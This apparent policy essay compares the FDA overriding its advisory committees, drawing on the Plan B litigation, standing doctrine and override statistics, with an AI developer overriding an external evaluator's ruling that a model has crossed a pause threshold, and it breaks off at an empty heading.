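# Why an AI developer overriding an external evaluator differs from the FDA overriding its advisory panel

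## An agency overriding its panel and a developer overriding its evaluator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. For some of its harder decisions, it convenes an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses the evidence and often votes on it. The FDA may then do the opposite of what the panel advised. People sometimes offer this arrangement as a model for artificial intelligence. A company could ask an outside organisation whether one of its models has become too dangerous to develop further without better safeguards, but the company would make the final decision.

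In the first of two invented cases, a drug company applies to sell a new treatment for a rare cancer. An advisory panel of eleven specialists spends a day on the trial data, and seven of them vote that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. A month later, a senior FDA official approves the drug anyway and signs a memorandum arguing that the panel gave too little weight to patients who have nothing else to try.

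An AI company is halfway through training a model. Under its published safety policy, the company would pause training if the model reached a specified level of capability, and wait until its safeguards were adequate for that level. An outside testing organisation examines an intermediate version and reports that the model is over that level. The company's executives read the report, conclude that the tests overstate what the model can do, and continue training.

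In both cases, whoever has final authority overrides the experts' advice or findings. For example, the FDA approved Zusduri, a bladder cancer treatment, on 12 June 2025, although its cancer-drug committee had voted 5–4 against the drug's balance of benefit and risk a month earlier, according to Fierce Pharma's *UroGen's Zusduri wins FDA's blessing*.

### The agency and its committee

A company that applies to the FDA to sell a product, called the sponsor, has to make the case for approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, describes the sequence for drugs: laboratory studies of dosing and toxicity, then several phases of clinical trials with thousands of patients, then an application that an FDA review team has six to ten months to judge. This kind of scheme is called approval regulation. A firm cannot legally market the product, or in some versions even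 develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

The scheme grew out of a mass poisoning in 1937. The S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of liquid sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison also used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring evidence of a drug's safety before it could be sold.

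The FDA's advisory committees were created to help the agency, not to act as a second regulator. According to the FDA, a committee ordinarily has nine standing members, whom the agency appoints for terms of one to four years. Most members are physicians, statisticians and other scientists, and most committees also have a consumer representative and an industry representative. People can nominate themselves or others. The agency announces each meeting at least 15 days ahead, and members of the public can speak at it.

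The director of the FDA division reviewing a product usually decides whether to hold an advisory committee meeting. This discretion matters because the agency can avoid overriding a committee by not consulting one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 55% of the drugs the FDA approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6% in 2021. Meetings became even rarer in late 2025, though BioCentury's *FDA regulatory moves reflect a steadying ship* (2026) described two committee referrals as a sign that the agency was returning to its earlier practice.

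When a committee does vote, the vote does not bind the FDA. Federal regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, give the FDA's Commissioner "sole discretion" over what to do next. A court can still set aside the final decision if it is unlawful or unreasoned.

### The developer and its evaluator

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A pause threshold is a level of capability or risk at which such a company has said it would stop training or deploying a model until safeguards are adequate.

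Anthropic published the first policy of this sort in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the protections matched to that level were not ready. One later threshold was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company, with no human help. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, but any developer that keeps or adopts one still has to decide who determines when a model has crossed a threshold.

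Developers have a financial incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a reason not to leave that decision to them. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself cited this incentive as a ground for rewriting its policy, since crossing a higher threshold would require very costly protections or even a pause. The incentive does more harm because test results are often ambiguous, so somebody has to judge whether a model that succeeds on some tasks and fails on others can do the work of a junior researcher.

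An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's own risk assessment. A threshold ruling is the evaluator's formal finding that a pause threshold has or has not been crossed. A developer might also want such a ruling for its own protection. When a company announces that its model is below the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell how hard it looked, so a finding from someone with nothing to gain is more credible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which records the discussions at a workshop on the subject, makes a similar point about setting thresholds: the legitimacy of the result depends on its technical quality and on whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge.

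An evaluator's independence depends on the terms of its work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes testing by the developer, by contractors, and by third parties with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Under this scheme, an organisation that a developer hires to rule on its thresholds looks more like a contractor, even if the developer calls it a third party. Even a true third party needs the developer's permission to access a model still in training.

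Some developers have not promised a ruling. One company, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that once a model sets off an alert it will analyse the risk by "involving internal and external experts as needed", and the company decides when they are needed. More recent promises give outsiders more access. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI committed to the same. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

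### The two overrides side by side

| | FDA overrides its committee | Developer overrides its evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | FDA officials | The developer's own leadership |
| Who gains from continuing? | The sponsor, which wants to sell the drug | The developer, which wants to finish and sell the model |
| Who picks the experts? | The FDA, though anyone may nominate | Usually the developer, which also controls access to the model |
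| What happens if nobody acts? | A new drug stays off the market | Training goes on |
| Who can review the decision? | A court, if someone entitled to sue does so | Nobody outside the company, unless a law or contract provides for it |

The entry on inaction needs a qualification, because the FDA also convenes committees about products already on sale. If the agency does nothing, those products stay on the market. A threshold ruling in the middle of a training run is more like that situation than a new application, because training is already under way and continues unless someone stops it.

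Much of the rest of the table follows from the number of parties involved. A drug decision involves a sponsor, an agency and a committee. The AI case has only a developer and an evaluator, so the developer acts as both sponsor and agency. This makes it an interested decision-maker, meaning one who gains or loses personally or commercially from the decision. The FDA may not be perfectly disinterested either. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* notes that some critics have suggested the agency approved certain products out of favouritism towards the companies.

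### Why the FDA model appeals

The most obvious benefit of outside advisers is their expertise. No agency can employ a leading specialist in every disease, and the FDA describes its committees as a way to get independent professional advice on questions that its own staff find difficult. The problem is worse for AI thresholds. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes knowledge that a software company's staff may not have, and judging whether it could break into a power grid takes quite different knowledge.

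A committee's vote is harder to reinterpret than its discussion, which can run for hours and support almost any summary. When the FDA was reconsidering how it uses committees in 2024, the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills defended votes on this ground, adding that a recorded vote makes the agency more likely to explain itself publicly when it decides differently. Advice can therefore constrain a decision-maker even when it is not binding, but only weakly. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 survey of more than 400 committee members by the firm 3D Communications, in which 94% agreed that the FDA should develop a process for communicating its reasons when it departs from a committee's advice. This suggests that the agency does not already explain such decisions reliably.

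The FDA model also gives final responsibility to the agency. Committee members meet for a day or so and go back to their jobs, while the agency has to deal with the consequences of an approval. The agency must also weigh things that the question put to the committee may leave out, such as how few treatments a group of patients has. One committee member told the Federation of American Scientists, "These are not decisions about evidence only. Ever." Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person, not a committee, to be responsible for every consequential decision about advanced AI, so that someone can be asked afterwards why the answer was yes. This supports having a single final decision-maker, though not necessarily the developer, since they also want somebody outside the company to hold the power to stop it.

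A developer could also argue that evaluators make mistakes. The science of testing AI models is young, and Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the benchmarks for some kinds of harm contested and underdeveloped, though it makes an exception for cybersecurity, where a model either exploits a software flaw or does not. The developer has also usually spent far longer with the model than the evaluator. If a hasty finding could halt a very expensive training run and there were no way to correct the finding, a right to override would be a sensible safeguard. This seems to be the best argument for leaving the developer some say, and it does not depend on the comparison with the FDA.

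Proposals to use the FDA as a precedent predate the question of threshold rulings and mostly concern AI oversight more broadly. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined what oversight of general-purpose AI models could learn from the agency. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* is another early account of FDA-style regulation for frontier AI. *Certified Safe*, also from 2024, gives several reasons why approval regulation might suit the industry: developers build their models in a fairly standard sequence of steps, only a few firms can afford to build the most capable ones, and a duty to demonstrate safety would make firms disclose information they now keep private. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers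 the comparison with aircraft inspection, but his proposal is similar. The Decoder reports that he wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that can block or withdraw a model.

AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation critical of the industry, found that FDA-style review carries over best to particular applications of AI, where a reviewer can check whether a product works for its stated purpose, and much less easily to the general-purpose models they are built on. Just Security similarly objects that a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula, whereas a model's behaviour depends on further training, its users and the other systems it connects to.

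These proposals all put a public authority in the FDA's place, with the developer as the sponsor asking for permission. A developer that cites the FDA to justify overriding its own evaluator is instead comparing itself to the agency and the evaluator to the agency's advisory committee. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because both are called the FDA model. The United States does not yet have such a public authority for AI. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, and *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) described government vetting as still voluntary in August. Until a law gives a threshold ruling force, it binds the developer only as far as the developer agrees.

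### Advisory, binding and presumptive rulings

A threshold ruling could have advisory, binding, or presumptive force. The developer may reject an advisory ruling on its own authority but must obey a binding one. A presumptive ruling takes effect and stands unless the developer persuades a neutral reviewer to lift it.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case delivers its finding, and the executives sincerely believe the tests are wrong. If the ruling is advisory, they can say so and keep training. If it is binding, they must stop immediately, whatever they believe. If it is presumptive, they must also stop immediately, but they can take their evidence to the reviewer and resume training only if the reviewer finds it good enough.

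## How the FDA overrides its advisers and what courts can check

The FDA can decide against a committee's vote at the end of a long procedure, most of which the agency controls. A court may review the decision afterwards, but only if a plaintiff with standing sues.

### From staff review to signed decision

US law gives the power to approve drugs to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the FDA. The Secretary has delegated most of that power to the FDA's Commissioner, who leaves routine work to the agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. In *Tummino v. Torti*, a 2009 federal court opinion, Edward Korman described the usual process for requests to sell a prescription drug over the counter. Two of the center's review offices study the application, and the center may ask a committee for advice. The directors of the two offices then decide, and the center's director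 can change their decision. The Commissioner normally takes no part. The person who overrides a committee in this process would usually be an office director, who has both the staff's reviews and the committee's advice.

The FDA can usually choose whether to convene an advisory committee, but the federal food and drug regulations (eCFR, *Title 21*) call for committee hearings on some subjects, such as the safety of colour additives. Under these regulations, an advisory committee is a source of independent expertise that represents no particular interest, and a consulting firm that the FDA hires for advice does not count as one.

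FDA staff choose a meeting's topic and the expertise it needs, and the agency writes the questions. A committee may vote on several of them. Their wording affects what can later count as an override, since a panel that votes only on whether a drug is safe has given no opinion on whether to approve it.

FDA staff next screen members for conflicts of interest, a stage that Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined in March 2026. According to its report, *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), members disclose their investments, contracts and grants, those of their spouses and dependent children, and any relationships that might make them look partial. If staff find a financial conflict, they can exclude the member or seek a waiver. A waiver requires a finding that the interest is too small to affect the member's work, or that the need for the member's expertise outweighs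 the conflict. A separate authorisation covers members whose impartiality a reasonable person might question for other reasons. The non-voting members who represent industry are exempt from this screening, and in April 2025 the Commissioner announced that the FDA would remove them where the law allowed.

GAO found that screening for 17 meetings of the FDA's two opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025 led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorisations out of 496 invitations. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. Other drug committees had broadly similar results, though members of the cancer-drug committee received 24 waivers over roughly the same period.

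GAO criticized the FDA for not publishing its current method for judging advisers' financial conflicts. The agency withdrew its published ten-step procedure in 2019, intending to update it, but had issued no replacement by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required guidance on the subject. Outsiders therefore can't inspect some of the criteria the FDA uses to choose its advisers, or tell whether it admits and excludes members consistently. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the new guidance and publish its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed. GAO's finding is about transparency, and it would be a stretch to treat it as evidence that the FDA has biased a panel.

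At the meeting, the sponsor presents its case, and invited guests and members of the public may speak. GAO cites three studies of other FDA committees which found that companies seeking approval had given financial support to some of the public speakers or their organisations, often by paying for travel and lodging. The FDA encourages public speakers to disclose such support but does not require it. The agency publishes a transcript within 90 days.

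After the committee votes, the Commissioner has "sole discretion" over both the action the agency takes and the policy it expresses, under section 14.5 of Title 21 (as published on FindLaw). The regulation sets no stricter standard for rejecting a unanimous vote than a vote of seven to six, and it does not require the Commissioner to answer the committee's arguments.

The FDA still documents its decision when it overrides its advisers. Reviewers write memoranda with their recommendations, and an official notifies the sponsor of the outcome in a signed letter. Together with the application and its data, these documents form the administrative record, which a court reviews if someone sues.

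### The test a court applies

The duty to give reasons comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. It lets a court set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a dispute over a car-safety rule. An agency fails the test if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence or is too implausible to be attributed to a difference of view or the agency's expertise.

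Judges apply this test to the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so a government lawyer can't save a poorly explained decision by offering a better reason in court. They look for "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a phrase Korman quotes from an earlier FDA case. They don't ask whether they would have made the same decision.

Most overrides should pass this test. In the previous section's invented example, an official approved a cancer drug against the panel's vote. Even a judge who thought the panel had the better argument would uphold the approval, because the official's memorandum addresses the evidence and experts could reasonably disagree about it. A decision fails the test if it has no real explanation or if the stated reason isn't the real one.

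### Plan B

*Tummino v. Torti* involved a decision of the second kind. Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best within 24 hours of intercourse and loses its effectiveness after 72, so a delay in finding a doctor can make it useless. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In February 2001 an association of reproductive health professionals and 65 other organisations filed a citizen petition, a formal request open to any interested person, asking the agency to let women of all ages buy it without a prescription. The drug's sponsor applied for the same change in April 2003.

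The FDA referred the question to a joint meeting of two of its committees. Normally, staff in the drug center propose new members and send the names to the Commissioner's office for clearance. This time, the Commissioner's office sent names to the staff. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, testified that the Commissioner's office had rejected many qualified nominees in favour of people who shared an ideological viewpoint, and that many of its own candidates were active in the anti-abortion movement. The office described its aim as a "balance of opinion".

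On 16 December 2003 the committees still voted 23 to 4 to recommend over-the-counter sale without age limits. They agreed unanimously that the drug was safe to sell that way. They also voted 27 to 1 that the sponsor's study of how women used the drug could indicate how all likely buyers, including younger teenagers, would behave.

Within a few weeks, two senior officials told Kweder and her superior, John Jenkins, that the application could not succeed in that round. According to Kweder, one of them said that the White House had played a part in the decision and that many constituents would be very unhappy if Plan B were sold over the counter. On 15 January 2004, before the review teams had finished their reviews, Steven Galson, the acting director of the drug center, told them that the Commissioner's office had decided to refuse the application. Jenkins testified that Galson later confided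 that he felt he had no choice and wasn't sure he would keep his job if he disagreed. Galson gave a milder account to GAO's 2005 investigation, saying that he had been "90 percent sure" in January but made his final decision only shortly before the refusal went out in May.

Staff reviewers kept recommending approval throughout that spring. The directors who would normally have signed the decision letter disagreed with it and did not sign, so Galson signed it himself. He cited a lack of data on young adolescents. Only 22 people aged 16 or under had enrolled in the sponsor's main study, and he did not think their behaviour could be predicted from that of older women. The committees had voted 27 to 1 the other way on this point, and the FDA had long made the same inference for other contraceptives.

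Two more years of delay followed. In early 2005 Galson was ready to approve sales to women of 17 and over, but Lester Crawford, then acting Commissioner, took the decision away from him, and the review stopped for seven months. Two senators blocked Crawford's confirmation until the administration promised action by September. The Senate confirmed him in July, and in August he put the decision off again. The FDA denied the citizen petition in June 2006 and approved over-the-counter sales to women of 18 and over that August. It had signalled the change one day before the confirmation hearing of Crawford's successor.

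### What the override counted for

Korman ruled in March 2009 that the FDA had not acted in good faith, based on two groups of evidence. The first group showed that the White House had pressured the agency and that the agency had timed decisions to help its nominees win Senate confirmation. Under the precedents he cited, a decision is invalid if political pressure led the agency to weigh factors that the statute does not allow it to consider.

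The second group consisted of departures from the FDA's normal procedure. Korman called the override the "most glaring" of these. Between 1994 and 2004, committees had reviewed 23 applications for over-the-counter sale, and Plan B was the only one the FDA refused after a vote in favour. He discussed four other departures: the appointments for ideological balance, the White House's involvement, the decision apparently made before the reviews were complete, and the refusal to draw on data from older users.

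In the same passage Korman acknowledged that committees do not have the final say, so the override was evidence of bad faith but not unlawful in itself. It carried weight because such overrides were rare. If an agency often rejects its committees' advice, a court can infer very little from one more rejection, so the agencies that override most often are the hardest to challenge on this ground.

Korman allowed that it may have been rational for the FDA to consider how adolescents think, which was its stated reason for the refusal. The problem was the unrebutted evidence that this concern had come from political pressure. If an official had refused the application on the same ground after reading the finished reviews, and without any word from the White House, the refusal might well have survived in court despite the 23–4 vote.

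The source of that evidence matters because courts usually review only the administrative record. They can go beyond it after a strong showing of bad faith, and the plaintiffs had questioned FDA officials under oath. Without that testimony and GAO's investigation, the papers would have shown only a committee vote, a series of favourable reviews and a senior official's letter giving a scientific reason to disagree.

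Even so, Korman ordered a limited remedy. He cancelled the FDA's denial of the petition and sent the matter back to the agency to reconsider. He declined to order unrestricted sales because he thought the FDA was better placed to judge whether children of 11 or 12 could use the drug safely without a prescription. But he gave the FDA 30 days to let 17-year-olds buy Plan B on the same terms as adults. The agency's leaders had already found the science sufficient for 17-year-olds, and their remaining argument, that pharmacists could enforce an age limit of 18 but not one of 17, had no credibility.

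In December 2011 the new Commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, concluded that a one-pill version of the drug was safe to sell without a prescription to all females of child-bearing age. Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered her to refuse permission, and the FDA denied the citizen petition five days later. In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Judge Korman again ruled against the government. He called Sebelius's motive "obviously political" and found that the denial rested on unexplained departures from FDA policy. Under the legal authorities he cited, an agency may change its policies but must acknowledge and justify the change. This second case centred on the Secretary overruling the FDA, not on a committee vote, but the court tested her decision in much the same way as in the first.

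### Who can bring a case

A federal court will examine an override only if the person suing has standing, which requires a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a ruling would probably remedy. A sponsor whose drug is rejected easily meets this test, and the drug statute expressly lets it challenge the refusal in a court of appeals. People who want the drug can also have standing. The plaintiffs in *Tummino v. Torti* included girls under 16 who needed a prescription for a drug they would have to take within three days. Judge Korman accepted that burden and the anxiety it caused as an injury.

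People who think the FDA has been too lenient have a much weaker position in court. In 2016 and 2021, the FDA relaxed its restrictions on mifepristone, a drug used to end pregnancies, and a group of doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing to sue. The Court wrote that a "desire to make a drug less available for others" was not enough (quoted in DLA Piper's *What's it to you?*, 2024). The justices did not consider whether the FDA had been right to relax the restrictions, as Howe notes in *Supreme Court preserves access to abortion pill*.

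Under the ruling, people can still sue over the government's regulation of someone else. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), they must show that third parties have reacted or will probably react to the regulation in predictable ways, and that those reactions have injured or will probably injure them. This is hard to show for a drug that may turn out to be dangerous, because the harm from a bad approval falls on future patients, most of whom don't know they will be harmed. A patient whom the drug has already injured could probably meet the test, but only after the harm has occurred. Under an older precedent cited in the case, no one gains standing merely because there would otherwise be nobody who could sue.

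Louisiana is testing whether a state can challenge an FDA decision in court. It bans nearly all abortions, and in October 2025 it challenged a 2023 FDA decision that allowed patients to obtain mifepristone without seeing a provider in person. The law is unsettled, as the case history in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louisiana v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration* shows. On 1 May 2026 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that the state had standing because the decision undermined its laws and cost it money. The cost was small. Washington Examiner's *Appeals court temporarily blocks mail-order abortion nationwide* reported that Louisiana had identified $92,000 in Medicaid costs for two women's emergency care. The judges also thought the state was likely to win, partly because the FDA had first stopped requiring in-person visits and then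 used the resulting lack of data to support its decision.

Two weeks later the Supreme Court put that order on hold without giving reasons. The FDA's lawyers argued in their *Defendants Response Brief* (2026) that neither kind of harm gives Louisiana standing. Another Fifth Circuit panel heard the appeal in September and asked the state's lawyer tough questions about standing, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*. If Louisiana wins, states will be able to challenge lenient FDA decisions, at least where they can point to a conflict with their own laws or a cost to their budgets. A general worry about safety would still not give them standing.

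Leniency is even harder to challenge when it takes the form of inaction. Justice Samuel Alito raised this in his dissent from *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court order that put the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold. He wrote that even if a court restored the old restriction on mifepristone, the FDA could decline to enforce it. The agency could then plausibly argue, under the 1985 precedent *Heckler v. Chaney*, that no court may review a decision not to enforce.

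### How far judicial review separates the two overrides

In *Tummino v. Torti*, a court reviewed the FDA's refusal to allow the wider access its advisory committees had favoured. A developer that keeps training after an evaluator reports a crossed threshold overrides its experts in the opposite direction, by going ahead when they have called for caution. The case is therefore weaker support than it seems for the argument that the FDA's override is acceptable because a judge can review it, whereas nobody can review the developer's.

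Courts are a much better check on an agency that is too cautious than on one that is too lenient. The FDA's equivalent of the developer's override is approving a drug after a negative vote, as it did with the bladder cancer drug Zusduri. The sponsor then has no reason to sue, and a doctor who simply agrees with the committee's majority would probably have no standing under the 2024 ruling. So the FDA official who signs the approval may face little more risk of a court order than the developer's executives do.

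Some of the difference between the FDA and an AI developer remains even if nobody sues, because several of the FDA's obligations don't depend on a lawsuit. The committee meets in public, the transcript is released whatever the agency decides, and staff who disagree put their views in a permanent record. Congress can also act without standing to sue. Its members prompted GAO's investigation of Plan B, and senators used their power over appointments to demand a decision. A developer faces none of these checks by default, and it may not even have to reveal that its evaluator objected unless it has agreed to do so.

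The same imbalance would probably affect an AI licensing authority if Congress created one like the FDA. A developer that was refused a licence could easily show a court that it had been injured. People who feared that the authority had licensed a dangerous model would have to show that the model was likely to injure them, which may be impossible before something goes wrong. Judges would then hear mostly from developers, and the authority would learn that it was more likely to be sued for refusing a licence than for granting one. A statute could counter this by requiring the authority to publish its reasons whenever it licensed a model over an evaluator's objection, whether or not anyone could sue.

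## How neutral the FDA is, judged by its record of overrides

Courts seldom hear complaints that the FDA was too lenient, so the case for trusting it with the final decision depends partly on how it behaves when no judge is likely to check. The FDA overrides both yes and no votes from its committees, whereas an agency that simply wanted more drugs on the market would override only the no votes. Several research teams have measured how often the FDA overrides its committees, and their results seem to conflict because they counted different things.

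### Which way the FDA departs from its committees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) reviewed the public documents of every FDA advisory committee meeting from 2008 to 2015, on medical devices as well as drugs. It compared the votes at 376 meetings with what the agency then did. The FDA's final action went against the committee in 22% of cases. The agency was more restrictive than its advisers in three-quarters of those disagreements and less restrictive in the other quarter.

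This looks like the record of a cautious regulator. The FDA was also more likely to disagree with a committee whose own members were divided, which is consistent with caution. Public speakers, media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference to how often the agency disagreed. That is only mildly reassuring, because if a sponsor swayed both the committee and the agency, they would agree, and nothing unusual would appear in the study's data.

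The FDA's stricter decisions were often temporary. Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that 48 of the 62 stricter decisions concerned new products, and that 29 of those products later won approval. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that the team had to reduce each meeting to a single yes-or-no question, so the figures leave out any hesitation members expressed as they voted.

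### When the product is already on sale

Only 27 of the 376 meetings dealt with safety actions, meaning a new warning on a product's label, a programme to manage its risks, or its withdrawal from the market. The pattern reversed at these meetings. The FDA went against the committee in 13 cases, and in 12 of them it was more lenient than the committee, because it had not taken the safety action within a year. Safety meetings made up 7% of the sample but produced 12 of the 21 lenient decisions.

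A reluctance to change things explains both patterns better than caution does, because doing nothing keeps new products off the market and leaves existing ones on it. The published counts imply that the agency declined to make a change its advisers had favoured in 73 of the 83 disagreements: 48 approvals of new products, 13 approvals of new uses for existing products and 12 safety actions.

A ruling to pause an AI model already in use is much more like the safety meetings than a new approval. Customers rely on the model, and some have built their own products on it, so a pause would take something away from them. As with a training run under way, nothing changes until somebody decides to restrict the model. The FDA's 13 out of 27 is therefore a better guide than its 22% to how often a decision-maker would reject such a ruling, although the FDA, unlike an AI developer, had no sales of its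 own to lose.

Twenty-seven meetings is a small sample, though, and a later study gives a much more favourable figure. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 23 of 26 votes on safety. In the other three, the agency did less than the committee wanted, for example by declining to take a type of inhaled epinephrine off over-the-counter sale.

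The gap most likely exists because the two studies allowed different amounts of time. Zhang and colleagues counted only what the FDA did within a year, while Daval and colleagues counted whatever it had done by November 2022, more than a decade after the earliest votes. The two samples also cover different years, and the second leaves out devices. If delay explains most of the gap, the FDA usually takes the safety step its advisers recommend, but often late. A late warning on a drug label still protects later patients, but a pause that comes a year late may be useless, since the AI developer could have finished training the model by then and replaced it with a stronger one.

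### Approvals after the first year

Timing also matters for new drugs. Daval and colleagues checked the outcome of each approval vote twice, first one year after the meeting and then in November 2022.

| FDA action against the committee's vote on a new drug | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee voted for approval, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 (15%) | 5 of 147 (3%) |
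| Committee voted against approval, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

At one year, the FDA was about as likely to depart from a favourable vote as from an unfavourable one. By the later date, it had approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported and a third of those they opposed. The later totals are slightly smaller because they exclude eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced.

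The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues mostly recorded the FDA's early answer, which was often "not yet". Daval and colleagues also recorded the later answer, by which time many sponsors had returned and won approval. Among drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

An approval two years after a negative vote is not necessarily an override, because the sponsor may have since produced the evidence the committee found missing. Some committees had asked for more evidence. Advisers voted to defer a decision on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until trial results arrived, and the FDA waited for them. Advisers also recommended a delay for two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA did not wait.

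The FDA rarely went back to the committee with the new evidence. It did so for six drugs that had failed their first vote, and each time the committee changed its mind and the agency approved the drug. In most other cases, nobody outside the FDA had a formal chance to say whether the new data resolved the old objections. An AI developer could similarly accept an unwelcome threshold ruling, run more tests of its own, and then resume without asking the external evaluator to look again.

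Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, read these results as a sign that the FDA had been "looking for reasons to approve drugs", according to Craven (2023) in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* ("adcomm" is short for advisory committee). She thought this might be harmless if the public wanted fast access to treatments and accepted the risk, but deeply concerning if it came from the industry's influence. Vote counts can't show whether the cause was public demand or industry influence.

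A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the FDA is neutral either. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for it: the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was already going to do, or the FDA may arrange the committee to favour the outcome it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half the people voting at 88 drug meetings were temporary members, brought in for particular meetings. The FDA followed 85% of those committees' recommendations within a year. In five meetings, the temporary and permanent members both disagreed with the FDA's eventual action, and in four of those, the FDA was stricter than its advisers.

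### The record since 2025

The investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA went against its advisory committees in three of seven cases in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Jefferies put the rate for 2020 to 2024 at 16%. In 2025, the agency approved Zusduri and the blood cancer drug Blenrep after negative votes and rejected SI-6603 after a positive one. The seven cases apparently leave out meetings about other matters, such as one in October 2025 where vaccine advisers discussed which strains to target.

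Three overrides in seven votes is weak evidence of a change. If the FDA still went against its panels 16% of the time, it would do so on three or more of seven votes about one year in eleven by chance. The fall in the number of meetings is harder to dismiss. Jefferies counted an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, and after July 2025 the FDA held none on a drug application for nine months. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug center, said of such meetings, "I don't think they're needed". He later appeared to soften this position, and he left the agency in November.

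In the summer of 2025 the FDA tried another format, holding two expert panels, one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy for menopause. Medical experts criticised both as one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research nonprofit, told BioSpace that the organisers didn't seem to want "any real difference of opinion". An agency that consults only people who agree with it will never have to override them, so a low override rate isn't enough to show that an agency is neutral.

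Committee meetings on drug applications resumed on 30 April 2026, and the first led to another override of sorts. The cancer committee voted 6 to 3 that AstraZeneca had not demonstrated a clinically meaningful benefit for its breast cancer drug camizestrant (CancerNetwork, *FDA ODAC Votes No to Camizestrant for HR+/HER2– ESR1 Advanced Breast Cancer*, 2026). On 4 September, the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval, which lets drugs for serious conditions onto the market on indirect evidence, and required AstraZeneca to run further studies. The FDA conceded in its announcement that nobody had yet confirmed a clinically meaningful benefit from switching patients to the drug early, before scans show the cancer progressing.

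The FDA more or less agreed with its committee on the question it had asked, but approved the drug anyway because it was applying a different test. A developer could likewise accept a ruling that its model had crossed a threshold and continue on a promise of more testing. The FDA, however, can enforce such a promise by moving to withdraw an accelerated approval if the later studies disappoint, and it has been stricter than its advisers in doing so. Daval and colleagues record that it requested the withdrawal of two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab after committees had voted to keep them. Nobody can enforce a developer's own promise in this way unless the developer has given someone the power.

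The FDA still follows some negative votes. In November 2026 it refused to approve deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after an advisory committee voted 9 to 3 that the data were insufficient, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026). The sponsor's shares lost nearly 80% of their value in after-hours trading.

### Aduhelm

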